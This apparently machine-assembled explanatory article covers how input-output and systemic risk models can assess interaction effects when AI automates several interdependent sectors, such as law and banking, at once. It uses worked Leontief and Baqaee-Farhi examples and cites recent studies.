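# Input-output and systemic risk models for assessing automation in many interdependent sectors at once

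## What it means to automate interdependent sectors at the same time

Input-output models and systemic risk models both trace how a change in one part of an economy affects the rest. An input-output model starts from a table of what each sector buys from every other sector and sells to final users in a year. A sector is a group of firms that make similar products, as classified in national accounts. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and statistical offices in many countries now publish the tables. Systemic risk models start from a failure, such as that of a bank or a factory, and trace how losses spread through loans and deliveries to firms that had no part in the failure.

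Artificial intelligence gives input-output and systemic risk models a new use. An analyst can estimate AI's effects on legal services, banking and software separately, then add up the estimates. The total is correct only if automation in one sector does not change the effect of automation in another. The question is whether analysts can use the models to predict when the total will be wrong, and in which direction.

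### Four links between sectors

Suppose law firms, banks and software companies all adopt AI in the same year. They affect one another first through what they buy. Banks buy contracts and legal advice from law firms, both buy software, and software companies borrow from banks and hire law firms. If AI makes contracts cheaper, a bank's costs fall even if the bank doesn't use AI itself. If a software supplier stops delivering, the bank may not be able to process payments.

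Sectors also hire from an overlapping pool of workers. A paralegal who loses a job at a law firm might move to a bank's compliance department, but not if the bank is automating compliance that same year. When workers are scarce, though, a growing bank may need the people law firms let go.

Sectors are also linked through their workers, who buy what other sectors sell. Paralegals, tellers and programmers take out mortgages, buy apps and pay lawyers to handle their divorces. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), other firms lose sales when nothing replaces a displaced worker's lost wage.

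The last link between sectors runs through lenders and technology suppliers. A fund that loses money on loans to software companies has less to lend to a law firm. According to the Bank for International Settlements bulletin *AI disruption in private credit* (2026), US investment funds known as business development companies have lent around $115 billion to software firms, and a few of the largest funds share a pool of borrowers. Worries about AI had not yet affected those loans.

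Dependence on the same technology supplier is harder to see from outside. A law firm that pays for two AI services as a precaution gains little if both run in the same computing centre. On the morning of 3 September 2026, three competing services, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, all failed. Outages are common, but *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) noted that it is unusual for all three to go down at once. OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure problem, while SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that public information did not confirm a common cause. However, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (Bell, 2026) reported that SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners", so other companies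 were relying on the Memphis site.

### The interaction effect

The interaction effect is the effect of automating two sectors together minus the sum of the effects of automating each alone. Let E(A) be the change in some outcome, such as annual output, when sector A automates and sector B does not. Define E(B) the same way, and let E(A and B) be the change when both automate. Then

$$I(A,B) = E(A \text{ and } B) - E(A) - E(B).$$

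The following invented figures, in billions of dollars of annual output, show the main possibilities.

| Case | Law alone | Banking alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add up | +10 | +20 | +30 | 0 |
| Beneficial interaction | +10 | +20 | +36 | +6 |
| Harmful interaction | +10 | +20 | +24 | −6 |
| Harmful enough to reverse the gain | +10 | +20 | −5 | −35 |
| Worth doing only together | −5 | −5 | +10 | +20 |

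The interaction might be beneficial if cheaper contracts let banks make more loans, which bring law firms more contracts. It might be harmful if both sectors need the same scarce computing capacity and bid up its price. "Harmful" means only that the joint result is worse than the sum of the separate ones. In the third row, the economy still gains $24 billion.

The sign of the interaction also depends on which outcome E measures. If E counts jobs lost, a positive interaction is harmful. The same pair of sectors can have a beneficial interaction for output and a harmful one for employment.

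The formula is not special to economics. Epidemiologists use it to ask whether two causes of a disease do more damage together than their separate effects would suggest. In *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* it appears as the "interaction contrast", written with four levels of risk: both factors present, minus only the first, minus only the second, plus neither. Put that way, the interaction is also the amount by which automating banking changes the effect of automating law. Management scholars study the beneficial case under the name of complementarity, which Ennen and Richter (2009), in *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, describe as an interplay in which doing more of one thing raises the return on doing more of another. (In production theory "complements" has a narrower meaning: inputs that buyers do not readily swap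 for one another when relative prices change.)

An epidemiologist can separate the effects of two risk factors by comparing people who have neither, one, or both. Economists can't make the same comparison for AI in law firms and banks in 2027, because there will be only one 2027 economy to observe. If both sectors adopt AI, economists can observe the joint effect but must estimate the separate ones, which is the main reason to use a model.

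Whether two effects interact can depend on the scale used to measure them, a problem that *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a set of reporting guidelines, raises for medical research. Suppose automating law would raise output by 10%, automating banking would raise it by 20%, and automating both would raise it by 32%. The effects don't interact when measured as ratios, since 1.1 times 1.2 is 1.32, but measured as differences they have an interaction of two percentage points, since 10 plus 20 is only 30. Both scales are valid, but differences are the right choice for questions about total jobs or dollars, because those quantities add. Many economic models use logarithms, which turn multiplied effects into sums, so a reader comparing two models has to check which scale each one uses.

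Some researchers measure the interaction as a ratio instead of a difference. Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner (2026), in *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk*, define an amplification factor as the damage from a joint failure divided by the sum of the damages from separate failures. They illustrate it with a firm that has two suppliers and three customers. If one supplier fails, the firm runs at half its usual output using the other, and the network loses about 40% of its production. If both fail, the firm and its customers stop, and the loss is 100%. The factor is 100/80, or 1.25, and the interaction effect is an extra loss of 20 percentage points. The ratio is useful for comparing networks of different sizes, but it can make tiny losses look alarming. Two failures that each reduce output by 0.001% alone and by 0.1% together have a factor of 50.

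With more than two sectors, testing pairs is not enough, because some effects can appear only when three or more sectors are automated together. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* extends the epidemiologists' measure to these larger groups. Suppose three sectors would each displace 100 workers, and other employers have 250 suitable vacancies. Automating any one or two of the sectors leaves nobody unemployed, so every pairwise interaction is zero, but automating all three leaves 50 people without work. The vacancies are a buffer, something that absorbs a loss until it runs out. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, because twenty sectors make 190 pairs but more than a million combinations of all sizes.

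### Large effects, nonlinear effects and externalities

Debate about AI and the economy often runs these three together, and they call for different evidence.

Automating several sectors at once can have a large effect even when the sectors do not interact. If automating retail alone removed two million jobs, automating trucking alone removed one million, and automating both together removed three million, the interaction would be zero, and sector-by-sector estimates would have predicted the total. Conversely, two sectors with negligible separate effects can have a serious joint one, just as a factory may withstand the loss of either of its two suppliers but not both.

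An effect is nonlinear when doubling the cause does not double the result. An interaction requires some nonlinearity, because in a linear model the effect of two changes together is always the sum of their separate effects. But nonlinearity does not guarantee an interaction. Suppose that automating two sectors to degrees a and b raises output by E = √a + b². Both terms are nonlinear, but the interaction is zero because the gain from raising a does not depend on b. An interaction exists only if the cross-derivative ∂²E/∂a∂b differs from zero somewhere, and its size is the integral of that cross-derivative over the whole range of both changes. So evidence that automation has accelerating effects within one sector is not evidence that sectors amplify one another.

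An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on others and that the decision-maker ignores. It can arise even when effects are linear. In the basic model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, demand falls linearly as firms automate, and firms still automate more than is in their joint interest. Take ten identical firms, and suppose that replacing one worker saves the employer $30,000 a year but costs the ten firms together $40,000 in sales, because the worker spends less. The employer bears a tenth of the lost sales, $4,000, so it gains $26,000, while the group as a whole loses $10,000. If each firm replaces one worker, each ends up $10,000 worse off. The total loss of $100,000 is exactly ten times the loss from one replacement, so the market fails even though there is no interaction between the firms' replacements.

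The interaction between sectors can also be large without any of it being an externality between firms. If one company owned all the firms in two sectors, it would count every gain and loss that either sector caused in the other. In "big push" models of economic development, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas contrast with their own, interaction and externality occur together. An investment loses money for any sector that makes it alone but is profitable if all sectors make it at once, as in the last row of the table. The market therefore produces too little investment, not too much. The argument that adoption should be slower because firms ignore the harm they do to others is thus different from the argument that automating sectors together is more dangerous than automating them separately.

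### What kind of shock automation is

An automation shock is a change that lets machines or software do tasks that workers did. For example, a law firm that reviews loan contracts for a bank might start to use AI for the work. A full description of the shock gives its size, sector and date, but doesn't specify what changes inside a model.

The review may become cheaper. Economists would record this as a fall in the cost of producing legal services, which lowers the bank's bill.

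The firm may also need fewer hours of staff time per contract, which is a separate change because a cost can fall without altering the tasks people do. Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026) distinguish the two possibilities in *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*. They represent production as a line of tasks, where machines can do the tasks up to a certain point and only people can do the rest. Augmentation makes workers more productive at the tasks on their side of the point, while automation moves the point so that machines take over some of those tasks. The two usually occur together in practice, but a modeller has to specify how much of each there is.

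A firm that automates also begins to buy things it did not buy before. *How innovation affects labor markets* (2022), a Brookings Institution framework for judging innovations, includes the case in which an organisation needs less labour or more energy for the same output. An AI that reads contracts, for example, runs in a data centre that needs chips and electricity, which increases demand in sectors that may have automated nothing themselves.

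Finally, the system can fail. A law firm that has laid off its contract reviewers cannot bring them back to cover an outage that lasts an afternoon. The damage from an outage therefore depends on how much firms relied on the system and on what they kept in reserve, whether staff, a second supplier or time before a deadline.

A model that represents AI only as a fall in costs cannot be used to study outages, and one without a labour market will show no interaction through workers, even if sectors do interact that way in reality. When a model yields an interaction of zero, the first thing to check is whether its structure allows a nonzero result.

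Dates matter because "at the same time" does not refer to a fixed period. Two outages coincide if they overlap by an hour, while two waves of layoffs effectively coincide if the second begins before workers from the first have found new jobs, which may take years. The formula above compares automating both sectors with automating each alone. Comparing automating both now with automating one now and the other in five years requires a separate calculation with a model that includes time.

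### Why AI raises the question

A language model can draft a contract, summarise a loan application and write code, so one improved version can change all three kinds of work on the day of its release. Most machines, such as the power loom, serve a single industry. AI adoption has already spread well beyond the technology industry. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives and found that more than half of their firms had invested in AI. AI will not affect every sector equally. Brault and colleagues point to finance, law and professional services as the most exposed. These sectors also trade heavily with one another.

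The same generality creates common exposure, in which many firms depend on one thing, so a single event can hit them all without passing from one to the next. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls the extreme case a monoculture, where a bias in one leading model turns up in hiring, lending and content moderation. Common exposure differs from contagion, in which a loss spreads through a link between firms, and from an interaction, in which the combined effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. But it does most of its harm where a harmful interaction is already present. Suppose AI failures hit law and banking on one day in a hundred each, and each failure costs the affected sector $10 million. If the two sectors use unrelated systems, both fail together on one day in ten thousand. If they share a system, they fail together on one day in a hundred. As long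 as the losses simply add, the average daily loss is $200,000 either way, and sharing only concentrates the losses on fewer days. If a joint failure costs $30 million instead of $20 million, the average becomes $201,000 with separate systems and $300,000 with a shared one.

More automation does not necessarily make an economy less stable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which is mostly about far worse outcomes, acknowledges that redundancy, diversification and reliable fallback arrangements can make an automated economy more resilient.

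Most of the available methods were developed for other problems. Leontief's tables were used to calculate what an economy must produce to meet a given demand. Fialkowski and colleagues trace their field through the bank failures of 2008, Hurricane Katrina, the 2011 earthquake in Japan and the COVID-19 pandemic. Automation mostly adds capacity over years and firms seldom undo it, whereas an earthquake destroys capacity within minutes and people then rebuild. Disaster models can represent an AI outage with few changes, but they need more changes to represent cheaper production and displaced workers.

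## The input-output model and what it can say about automation

Leontief began building the first US input-output tables in 1932. According to *Leontief–BLS Partnership* (2001), he was inspired by the "tableau" of François Quesnay, an 18th-century French economist who had used it to work out how a change such as more spending on luxuries would affect France's net product. A table records only what sectors bought from one another in a past year. To turn it into a model, an economist has to assume what the sectors would buy if conditions changed.

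### Output and the purchases behind it

Leontief assumed that each sector buys inputs in fixed proportion to its output. Take an economy with two sectors, manufacturing and services, and let one unit of either be the amount that costs $1 billion at the starting prices. A unit of manufacturing uses 0.2 units of manufacturing and 0.4 of services. A unit of services uses 0.3 of manufacturing and 0.1 of services. These four numbers are the input coefficients, and they form a matrix with one column for each buyer:

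$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.3 \\ 0.4 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Write x for the outputs of the two sectors and f for final demand, meaning purchases by households, government, investors and foreigners. Output has to cover both what firms use up, Ax, and what final buyers take:

$$x = Ax + f, \quad \text{so} \quad x = (I - A)^{-1} f,$$

where I is the identity matrix. Economists call (I − A)⁻¹ the Leontief inverse. Here it is

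$$(I - A)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.50 & 0.50 \\ 0.67 & 1.33 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first column shows that one more unit of manufacturing for final buyers takes 1.5 units of manufacturing output and 0.67 of services. If final demand is 60 units of each product, each sector has to produce 120.

The inverse adds up successive rounds of purchases. To make the 60 units of each product that final buyers want, firms use 30 units of each. Making those takes another 15 of each, then 7.5, and the sum 60 + 30 + 15 + 7.5 + … approaches 120. In matrix form, the sum is (I + A + A² + A³ + …)f.

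The rounds shrink only if sectors don't use up more than they make. The Hawkins–Simon condition tests this by requiring all the leading principal minors of I − A to be positive. The two-sector example easily meets the condition because manufacturing uses less than one unit of its own output per unit it produces, and (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.1), or 0.72, exceeds the product of the two cross-purchases, 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.12.

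### Cheaper labour adds up

Wages are 0.3 per unit of manufacturing and 0.5 per unit of services, so when each sector has an output of 120, the wage bill is 36 + 60 = 96. In general, if l lists wages per unit and f is final demand, the wage bill is l(I − A)⁻¹f. If l lists workers per unit instead, the same formula gives the number of workers needed to meet that demand, including those who work for suppliers.

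If automation cuts labour per unit by a third, wages fall by 12 when only manufacturing automates, by 20 when only services automate, and by 32 when both do. The interaction effect is therefore zero. This holds for any table and any size of cut, because output depends on A and f, neither of which includes labour.

Leontief's model has a companion for prices. Each price has to cover the inputs plus value added, v, which here is wages and profit:

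$$p = pA + v, \quad \text{so} \quad p = v(I - A)^{-1}.$$

With a profit of 0.1 per unit in both sectors, both prices are 1. If only manufacturing automates and passes on its savings, its price falls by 0.15, more than the 0.10 it saves on its own wages, because its inputs also become cheaper. The price of services falls by 0.05 although service firms have changed nothing. Final buyers save 12 on the goods they were already buying. They save 20 if only services automates and 32 if both do, the same figures as before, so the effects add up exactly even though the two sectors depend heavily on each other.

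### Different purchases do not

Automation usually changes what firms buy as well as how many people they employ. In *How Automation that Substitutes for Labor Affects Production Networks*, Jackson and Kanik (2019) show theoretically that robots and AI that replace labour alter the links between sectors, while advances in goods that complement labour do not.

Gehrke (1998), in *Alfred Kähler's Die Theorie der Arbeiterfreisetzung durch die Maschine*, credits the German economist Alfred Kähler's 1933 dissertation with the first systematic analysis of displacement by machinery in a model of many sectors. In its main example, the machine-building industry adopts a method that cuts the labour needed per unit of machines from 0.4 to 0.17, but raises the coal and iron needed from 0.4 to 0.5 and the machines needed from 0.1 to 0.17. Kähler then followed the economy until the innovators had reinvested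 their extra profits and the displaced workers had jobs again. He thought a shortage of machines and buildings to work with delayed the workers' return to employment.

In the two-sector economy, suppose better software lets service firms halve their use of manufactured goods, from 0.3 to 0.15, or lets manufacturers halve their use of services, from 0.4 to 0.2. Final demand for each sector's output stays at 60.

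| Change | Total output | Fall in output | Wage bill | Fall in wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240.0 | – | 96.0 | – |
| Services use half as much manufacturing | 204.5 | 35.5 | 83.2 | 12.8 |
| Manufacturing uses half as much services | 200.0 | 40.0 | 78.2 | 17.8 |
| Both | 178.3 | 61.7 | 70.9 | 25.1 |

The separate falls in output sum to 75.5, but the joint fall is only 61.7. When service firms buy fewer manufactured goods, manufacturing shrinks and buys fewer services, so halving those purchases reduces output by less. Final buyers still receive 120 units in every row, so a fall in total output is a saving of effort. The overlap makes both the joint saving and the joint loss of wages smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

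The interaction works the other way when automation adds purchases, as when a law firm and a bank both start to rent computing power. If the two cross-purchases rise by half instead of falling by half, total output has to increase by 43.3 when only the first rises, 48.9 when only the second rises, and 126.7 when both do. The combined increase exceeds the sum of the separate ones by 34.4 because each sector's larger orders now lead to larger orders from the other. The economy can still meet final demand if either cross-purchase triples alone, but tripling both violates the Hawkins–Simon condition, which means that no level of output can meet that demand.

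The pattern holds for any number of sectors. The effect on total output of raising one coefficient is

$$\frac{\partial X}{\partial a_{ij}} = m_i x_j,$$

where X is total output, mᵢ is the total output needed to supply one unit of product i to final buyers, and xⱼ is the output of the sector that buys it. Raising any other coefficient can increase mᵢ or xⱼ but never reduce them. So when two sectors both increase their purchases, the joint effect on total output is at least the sum, and when both cut back, the joint saving is at most the sum.

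A change in purchases can also interact with a change in labour. The one-third cut in manufacturing labour removes 12 in wages at the original output, but only 9.5 if service firms have already halved their purchases of manufactured goods. The model is linear in final demand and in labour per unit when only one of them changes, so an analyst who represents automation only as a fall in labour per unit will find zero interaction in any economy.

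### Leontief and Duchin's projections to 2000

Leontief returned to the subject of automation late in life. In a 1982 passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he argued that computers were taking over mental work and that human labour might no longer be the principal factor of production. His subsequent study with Faye Duchin, *The future impact of automation on workers* (1986), was less alarming. It found no dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the economy could move smoothly from old technologies to new ones.

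Their model covered 89 industries and 53 occupations. It was dynamic, so a growing sector had to invest in equipment, which created work for the sectors that built it. The model represented robots, computers, computer-controlled machine tools, and electronic office and teaching equipment as changes to its coefficients. The final demand figures came mostly from a forecast by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

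The chapter *Implications of Technological Change*, by the economists Allan and Timothy Hunt, describes the four scenarios in detail. The first has no technical change after 1980. The second adds computer-based automation, and the third adds it faster. All three require more workers than the United States was likely to have, so the fourth lowers demand in the third until the available workforce can meet it.

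According to the National Academies' *Technology and Employment* (1987), the study projected that by 2000 automation would leave employment 8–12% below what the same output would require with unchanged technology. This figure measures labour saved relative to a hypothetical economy that would have needed more workers than were available, so it is not a forecast that 8–12% of workers would lose their jobs.

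Leontief and Duchin made bolder projections for particular occupations. They projected that between 1982 and 1995 total employment would grow by 34% but clerical employment would shrink by 1.4%, with 18% fewer bank tellers and 72% fewer office machine operators. Much of this rests on a few assumptions about typing. They assumed that a word processor saved 80% of a typist's time and that 70% of typists would have one by 1990. *Implications of Technological Change* points out that other studies they cited had found savings of 20% to 50%. Leontief and Duchin also assumed that word processors would create no lasting extra work, though people who can revise a letter easily tend to revise it more.

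Farming shows how a model of one technology can go wrong. The study allowed no productivity growth except from computers, and computers did little for farm work, so feeding a growing population took more farm workers. The study projected that their number would rise by 46% by 1995, increasing their share of all workers from 3.0% to 3.3%. *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor, 2015) reports that agriculture's share of the US workforce was down to 2% by 2000. The Hunts treat the farm figure as an artefact of the model, not a prediction, which is fair, but the same assumption inflated the projections for every occupation that computers barely affected.

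A fixed list of occupations was another limitation, because adjusting the coefficients of existing jobs could not add new ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) report in *The Race between Man and Machine* that about 70% of the roughly one million US software developers in 2000 held new job titles.

Unemployment in 2000 was about 4%, so the reassuring conclusion held up, but this was a weak test because the fourth scenario assumes full employment. Comparing the scenarios also cannot isolate interactions between sectors, because the scenarios vary how fast the economy adopts computers, not which sectors adopt them.

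### Objections and replies

The most damaging criticism of this kind of study is that it assumes nobody buys more when prices fall. Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, thought it inappropriate to fix the growth of demand and then assume a revolution in supply. The National Academies review describes evidence for their view from work by Levy and colleagues on five US industries between 1960 and 1980. Productivity growth raised demand enough to increase employment overall in coal mining, iron mining and aluminium, but not in steel or cars.

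A price response shrinks the job losses and also makes the effects of automating the two sectors interact. Suppose buyers in the two-sector economy keep spending 60 on each product as its price falls, and firms pass on all their wage savings. (This ignores the spending that displaced workers give up, which needs a separate model.) Automating manufacturing then removes 2.9 of wages instead of 12, and automating services removes 4.8 instead of 20. Automating both removes 8.7, which is 1.1 more than the sum. The quantity of goods and services that reaches final buyers rises by 13.7, 24.6 and 43.6 in the three cases, so the joint gain is 5.3 more than the sum. The change in buyers' behavior alone has turned a zero interaction into one that is harmful for employment and beneficial for consumption.

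Before Leontief and Duchin published, input-output economists had begun to relax the assumption that final demand is set outside the model. Ayres, Brautzsch and Mori's *Computer Integrated Manufacturing and Employment* (1987) describes a 1981 Austrian study by Fleissner and colleagues that estimated final demand with a statistical model. The study still left out the extra demand that lower prices create. In Canada, McCurdy's *Some Employment, Income, and Occupational Effects of Microelectronic-Based Technical Change* separated occupational shifts caused by changes in production from those caused by changes in final demand.

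*Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?* (Autor and Salomons, 2018) lists four responses that can offset displacement: the automating industry sells more, its customers and suppliers change their output, activity shifts between industries, and final demand rises. A basic input-output model is built for the second, so a study of production links alone may miss the others.

Critics also object to the fixed coefficients. In most input-output models, a sector buys the same amount of an input even if the input's price doubles. The usual reply is that a coefficient is fixed only within a scenario, and the analyst can change it for the next one. Leontief and Duchin added robots and word processors to their table this way. But the analyst has to supply the change, from engineering studies or from judgement. *Implications of Technological Change* warns that an elegant presentation can make readers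 credit the model with results that come from the assumptions. The chapter also praises Leontief and Duchin's study for stating its assumptions openly. At the time, the Bureau of Labor Statistics was much less open about how it handled technical change.

The basic model also assumes that sectors can meet any final demand without running short of workers or machines, which removes a likely source of interactions. Suppose that service firms in the example can produce at most 130 units, which leaves them 10 units of spare capacity. Six more units of final demand for manufacturing would require 4 more units of services, and six more units of final demand for services would require 8. The firms could meet either increase alone, but the two together require 12 units. The Leontief inverse would still give an output of 132, because the calculation doesn't include the capacity limit. Leontief and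 Duchin dealt with this partly by making sectors invest before they grew, and partly by scaling demand down to fit the workforce in the fourth scenario.

Ayres and colleagues conceded most of the criticisms and added some of their own, including that a table describes a sector's average technology and so doesn't distinguish the more advanced firms. They argued that any model captures one facet of reality, and that this one traces how a technology used in one sector affects jobs in the others. Studies of single industries can't do that. Ayres and colleagues wanted the model used alongside others, which seems right for AI as well. An input-output calculation can show which suppliers would be affected by a change in a bank's purchases, but not how many more loans people would take out if loans were cheaper.

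### Letting firms adjust

Recent models relax the fixed proportions. Koller, Luptacik and Nezinsky (2026), in *Impact of Automation on Employment and Productivity*, keep the coefficients for purchases between sectors but let each sector replace workers with machines. Output in sector j follows a Cobb–Douglas function,

$$x_j = \varepsilon_j L_j^{\alpha} K_j^{\beta} P_j^{\gamma},$$

where L is workers, K is ordinary capital, P is automation capital such as robots, and ε is a measure of overall productivity. The exponents can differ between sectors. The model finds the smallest total workforce that can meet a given final demand with the machines each sector has. Sectors can't lend machines to one another.

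This gives a nonlinear employment multiplier. In Leontief's model, 10% more output takes 10% more workers. Here automation capital is held fixed, so the extra output has to come from adding workers alone. Preliminary estimates for manufacturing as a whole, from data on 18 countries between 2010 and 2019, put α at about 0.41 and γ at about 0.12. With those values, 10% more output takes about 26% more workers. Doubling automation capital lets a sector produce the same output with about 19% fewer workers, and doubling it again saves another 15% of the original number.

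Despite that curvature, automating two sectors together reduces the number of workers needed by exactly the sum of the reductions from automating each alone. Final demand and the purchase coefficients fix every sector's output, so the number of workers a sector needs depends only on its own machines. The percentage effect on total employment does change, because automating one sector changes the other's share of the total.

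Koller, Nezinsky and Luptacik (2025) outline a variant in which interactions could appear, in an abstract for the same project. The variant maximises a measure of welfare with a limited workforce, so workers no longer needed in one sector can produce something in another.

The first application is to Austria in 2019, with the economy divided into nine sectors. All the robots are in three manufacturing sectors, and the one that uses robots most intensively has 72% of the robot capital. The other six sectors, including services, have none. Koller and colleagues report that the model calculates a smaller workforce than Austria actually employed, but they do not yet have estimates of how robots affect total employment. Even with those estimates, data on industrial robots would not cover AI in a bank or a law firm.

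In *Structural economic change under the digital transformation*, Dueñas and Mandel (2026) also let industries' purchases change. Their model covers 163 industries in 49 countries and regions, and its firms adjust prices, inputs and production step by step. Over ten years, the productivity of industries that supply digital goods and services rises by 35%. In one version, firms can't easily replace workers or capital with digital inputs. In the other, 49 exposed industries can do so more easily because their elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly buyers switch between inputs when relative prices change, is 0.80 instead of 0.33.

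EU output rises by about 4% in the first version and 5% in the second, and GDP by about 3% in both. In China and Korea the output of digital industries roughly doubles in the second version. Digital industries need fewer inputs per unit of output, while other industries rely on them more, so the model determines the input coefficients that Leontief held fixed. Workers move towards digital industries, and services typically lose less than 1% of their hours. The model fixes the number of workers in each country, so it can show people changing sectors but not a rise in unemployment.

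The world totals are close to linear in the size of the shock. When substitution is easiest, raising the productivity gain from 10% to 40% lifts the increase in output almost fourfold, from 2.3% to 9.1%. But only digital suppliers become more productive in these simulations, so the result gives no evidence about what happens when two sectors automate together. Dueñas and Mandel could use the model to study that case by raising productivity in finance alone, in business services alone, and then in both.

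## When sector gains add up and when they do not

To estimate how productivity gains in law and banking affect the whole economy, an economist has to decide how much weight to give each sector. In 1978 Charles Hulten proved that in an efficient economy, and for small changes, the sectors' sales determine the weights, and the weighted gains add up. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019), Baqaee and Farhi worked out what happens when the changes are large. Their result is the most useful one available for studying automation in several sectors at once, because it includes a term for the interaction between two sectors.

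### Hulten's theorem

Productivity here means total factor productivity (TFP), the output that a sector or an economy gets from a given quantity of inputs. A sector's Domar weight, written λ, is its sales divided by GDP. If Aᵢ is the productivity of sector i, Hulten's theorem is

$$d \log \text{TFP} = \sum_i \lambda_i \, d \log A_i.$$

In the earlier two-sector economy, manufacturing and services each sell 120 and GDP is 120, so both weights are 1. A 1% productivity gain in manufacturing therefore raises GDP by 1%, even though manufacturing's wages and profits make up only 40% of GDP. The weight is larger than that share because a manufacturer that gets more out of every input saves on purchases as well as on wages. The two weights add to 2, so a 1% gain in each sector raises GDP by 2%.

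If automation makes only labour more productive, the right weight for a sector's gain is its wage bill divided by GDP, which is 0.3 for manufacturing and 0.5 for services. These weights give the same savings of 12 and 20 that final buyers made when each sector cut its labour by a third.

In an efficient economy, a sector's sales are enough to estimate how much a productivity gain there adds to total output. A gain in banking also causes workers and supplies to move between sectors, but competition has already put them where they are worth most, so moving a few of them makes almost no difference to output. The remaining effect is the direct saving, which is proportional to what the economy spends on banking.

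The argument assumes that firms and workers take prices as given, and that no monopoly profit, tax or externality makes prices differ from costs. It also assumes that every type of worker finds a job at the going wage and that the total supply of labour and capital is fixed. The change also has to be small, which is the assumption AI is most likely to break. Baqaee and Farhi illustrate this problem by comparing electricity with the retailer Walmart. Both have Domar weights of around 4% in the United States, so Hulten's theorem implies that a failure of either would do the same damage.

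*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) applies a version of the theorem to tasks instead of sectors. The productivity gain equals the share of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on them. For instance, if AI cut costs by 13% on tasks that account for 5% of GDP, productivity would rise by 0.65%. *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI* (Lennox and Dixon, 2026) reports that Acemoglu estimated a gain of 0.66% over a decade. It also reports that Aghion and Bunel, who used the same theorem but read the evidence on tasks more optimistically, estimated about 0.68% a year, ten times as much. Acemoglu's low figure therefore comes from the inputs, which predate the current generation of models, and not from the theorem.

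The theorem implies no interactions between sectors. Each task contributes its weight times its saving, and the weight of a legal task stays the same whatever happens in banking. Acemoglu's method would therefore give an interaction of zero (on a logarithmic scale) for any pair of sectors in any economy.

### Two sectors that need each other

Suppose an economy consists of law and banking, each with half of total spending. Neither buys from the other, and workers cannot move between them. The elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and because it is below one, the two services are complements. Output is then

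$$Y = \left( \frac{1}{2A_L} + \frac{1}{2A_B} \right)^{-1},$$

which equals 1 when both productivities are 1.

If AI doubles productivity in law alone or in banking alone, output rises from 1 to 1.33. Doubling both raises output to 2, a gain of 1.00, while the separate gains sum to 0.67. The combined effect is also larger than the two separate effects multiplied together, since 1.33 times 1.33 is 1.78.

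When law doubles its output and banking doesn't, clients have more legal work than they can use with the banking available. The price of legal services drops to a quarter of the price of banking, and law's share of spending falls from a half to a third. Banking is now the bottleneck and has two-thirds of spending, so an improvement in banking is worth more than before.

Losses behave differently from gains. Halving productivity in either law or banking cuts output from 1 to 0.67, a loss of one third, and halving it in both cuts output to 0.50. The joint loss of 0.50 is smaller than the sum of the separate losses, 0.67, because once productivity in law has halved, much of what banking produces has already lost its value.

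This is a reason to automate many sectors at once rather than stagger adoption. After law has automated, each year of delay in banking forgoes 0.67 of output, twice what an analyst studying banking alone would expect. Output also rises more when productivity gains are spread across sectors than when they are concentrated in one. A 41% productivity gain in both sectors raises output to 1.41, while doubling productivity in one and leaving the other unchanged raises it only to 1.33.

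The example also weakens one argument for keeping AI systems separate. Suppose a failure halves a sector's output on one day in a hundred. With a shared system, both sectors fail on the same day and the economy loses 0.50 of that day's output. With separate systems, it loses 0.33 on each of two days, which is more in total. But the example assumes that buyers can make some use of whatever output is left. It also leaves out unemployment and falls in demand, so it omits the losses from automating quickly.

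### Why Domar weights move

Baqaee and Farhi generalise the example to any efficient economy. Writing aᵢ for the change in log Aᵢ, they add a second-order term to Hulten's sum:

$$\Delta \log Y \approx \sum_i \lambda_i a_i + \frac{1}{2} \sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial \lambda_i}{\partial \log A_j} \, a_i a_j.$$

The terms in which i and j differ are interactions. Law and banking interact to the extent that a productivity gain in banking changes law's Domar weight. If law's weight rises, the joint gain exceeds Hulten's sum of the separate effects, and if it falls, the joint gain is smaller than that sum. In the example, the derivative is 0.25, and the formula gives output 12.8% above the product of the separate effects when productivity doubles in both sectors. The exact figure is 12.5%, so the approximation works well even for a doubling.

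How far the weights move depends partly on how easily buyers substitute and whether workers can change sectors. The table repeats the law and banking example under different assumptions, using formulas that Baqaee and Farhi derive for workers who cannot move and for workers who move freely. A positive interaction means that the joint gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains, or that the joint loss is smaller than the sum of the separate losses.

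| Elasticity | Workers | One doubles | Both double | Interaction | One halves | Both halve | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Cannot move | 1.33 | 2.00 | +0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 | +0.17 |
| 0.5 | Move freely | 1.37 | 2.00 | +0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 | +0.13 |
| 1 | Either | 1.41 | 2.00 | +0.17 | 0.71 | 0.50 | +0.09 |
| 3 | Cannot move | 1.47 | 2.00 | +0.06 | 0.74 | 0.50 | +0.03 |
| 3 | Move freely | 1.58 | 2.00 | −0.16 | 0.79 | 0.50 | −0.08 |

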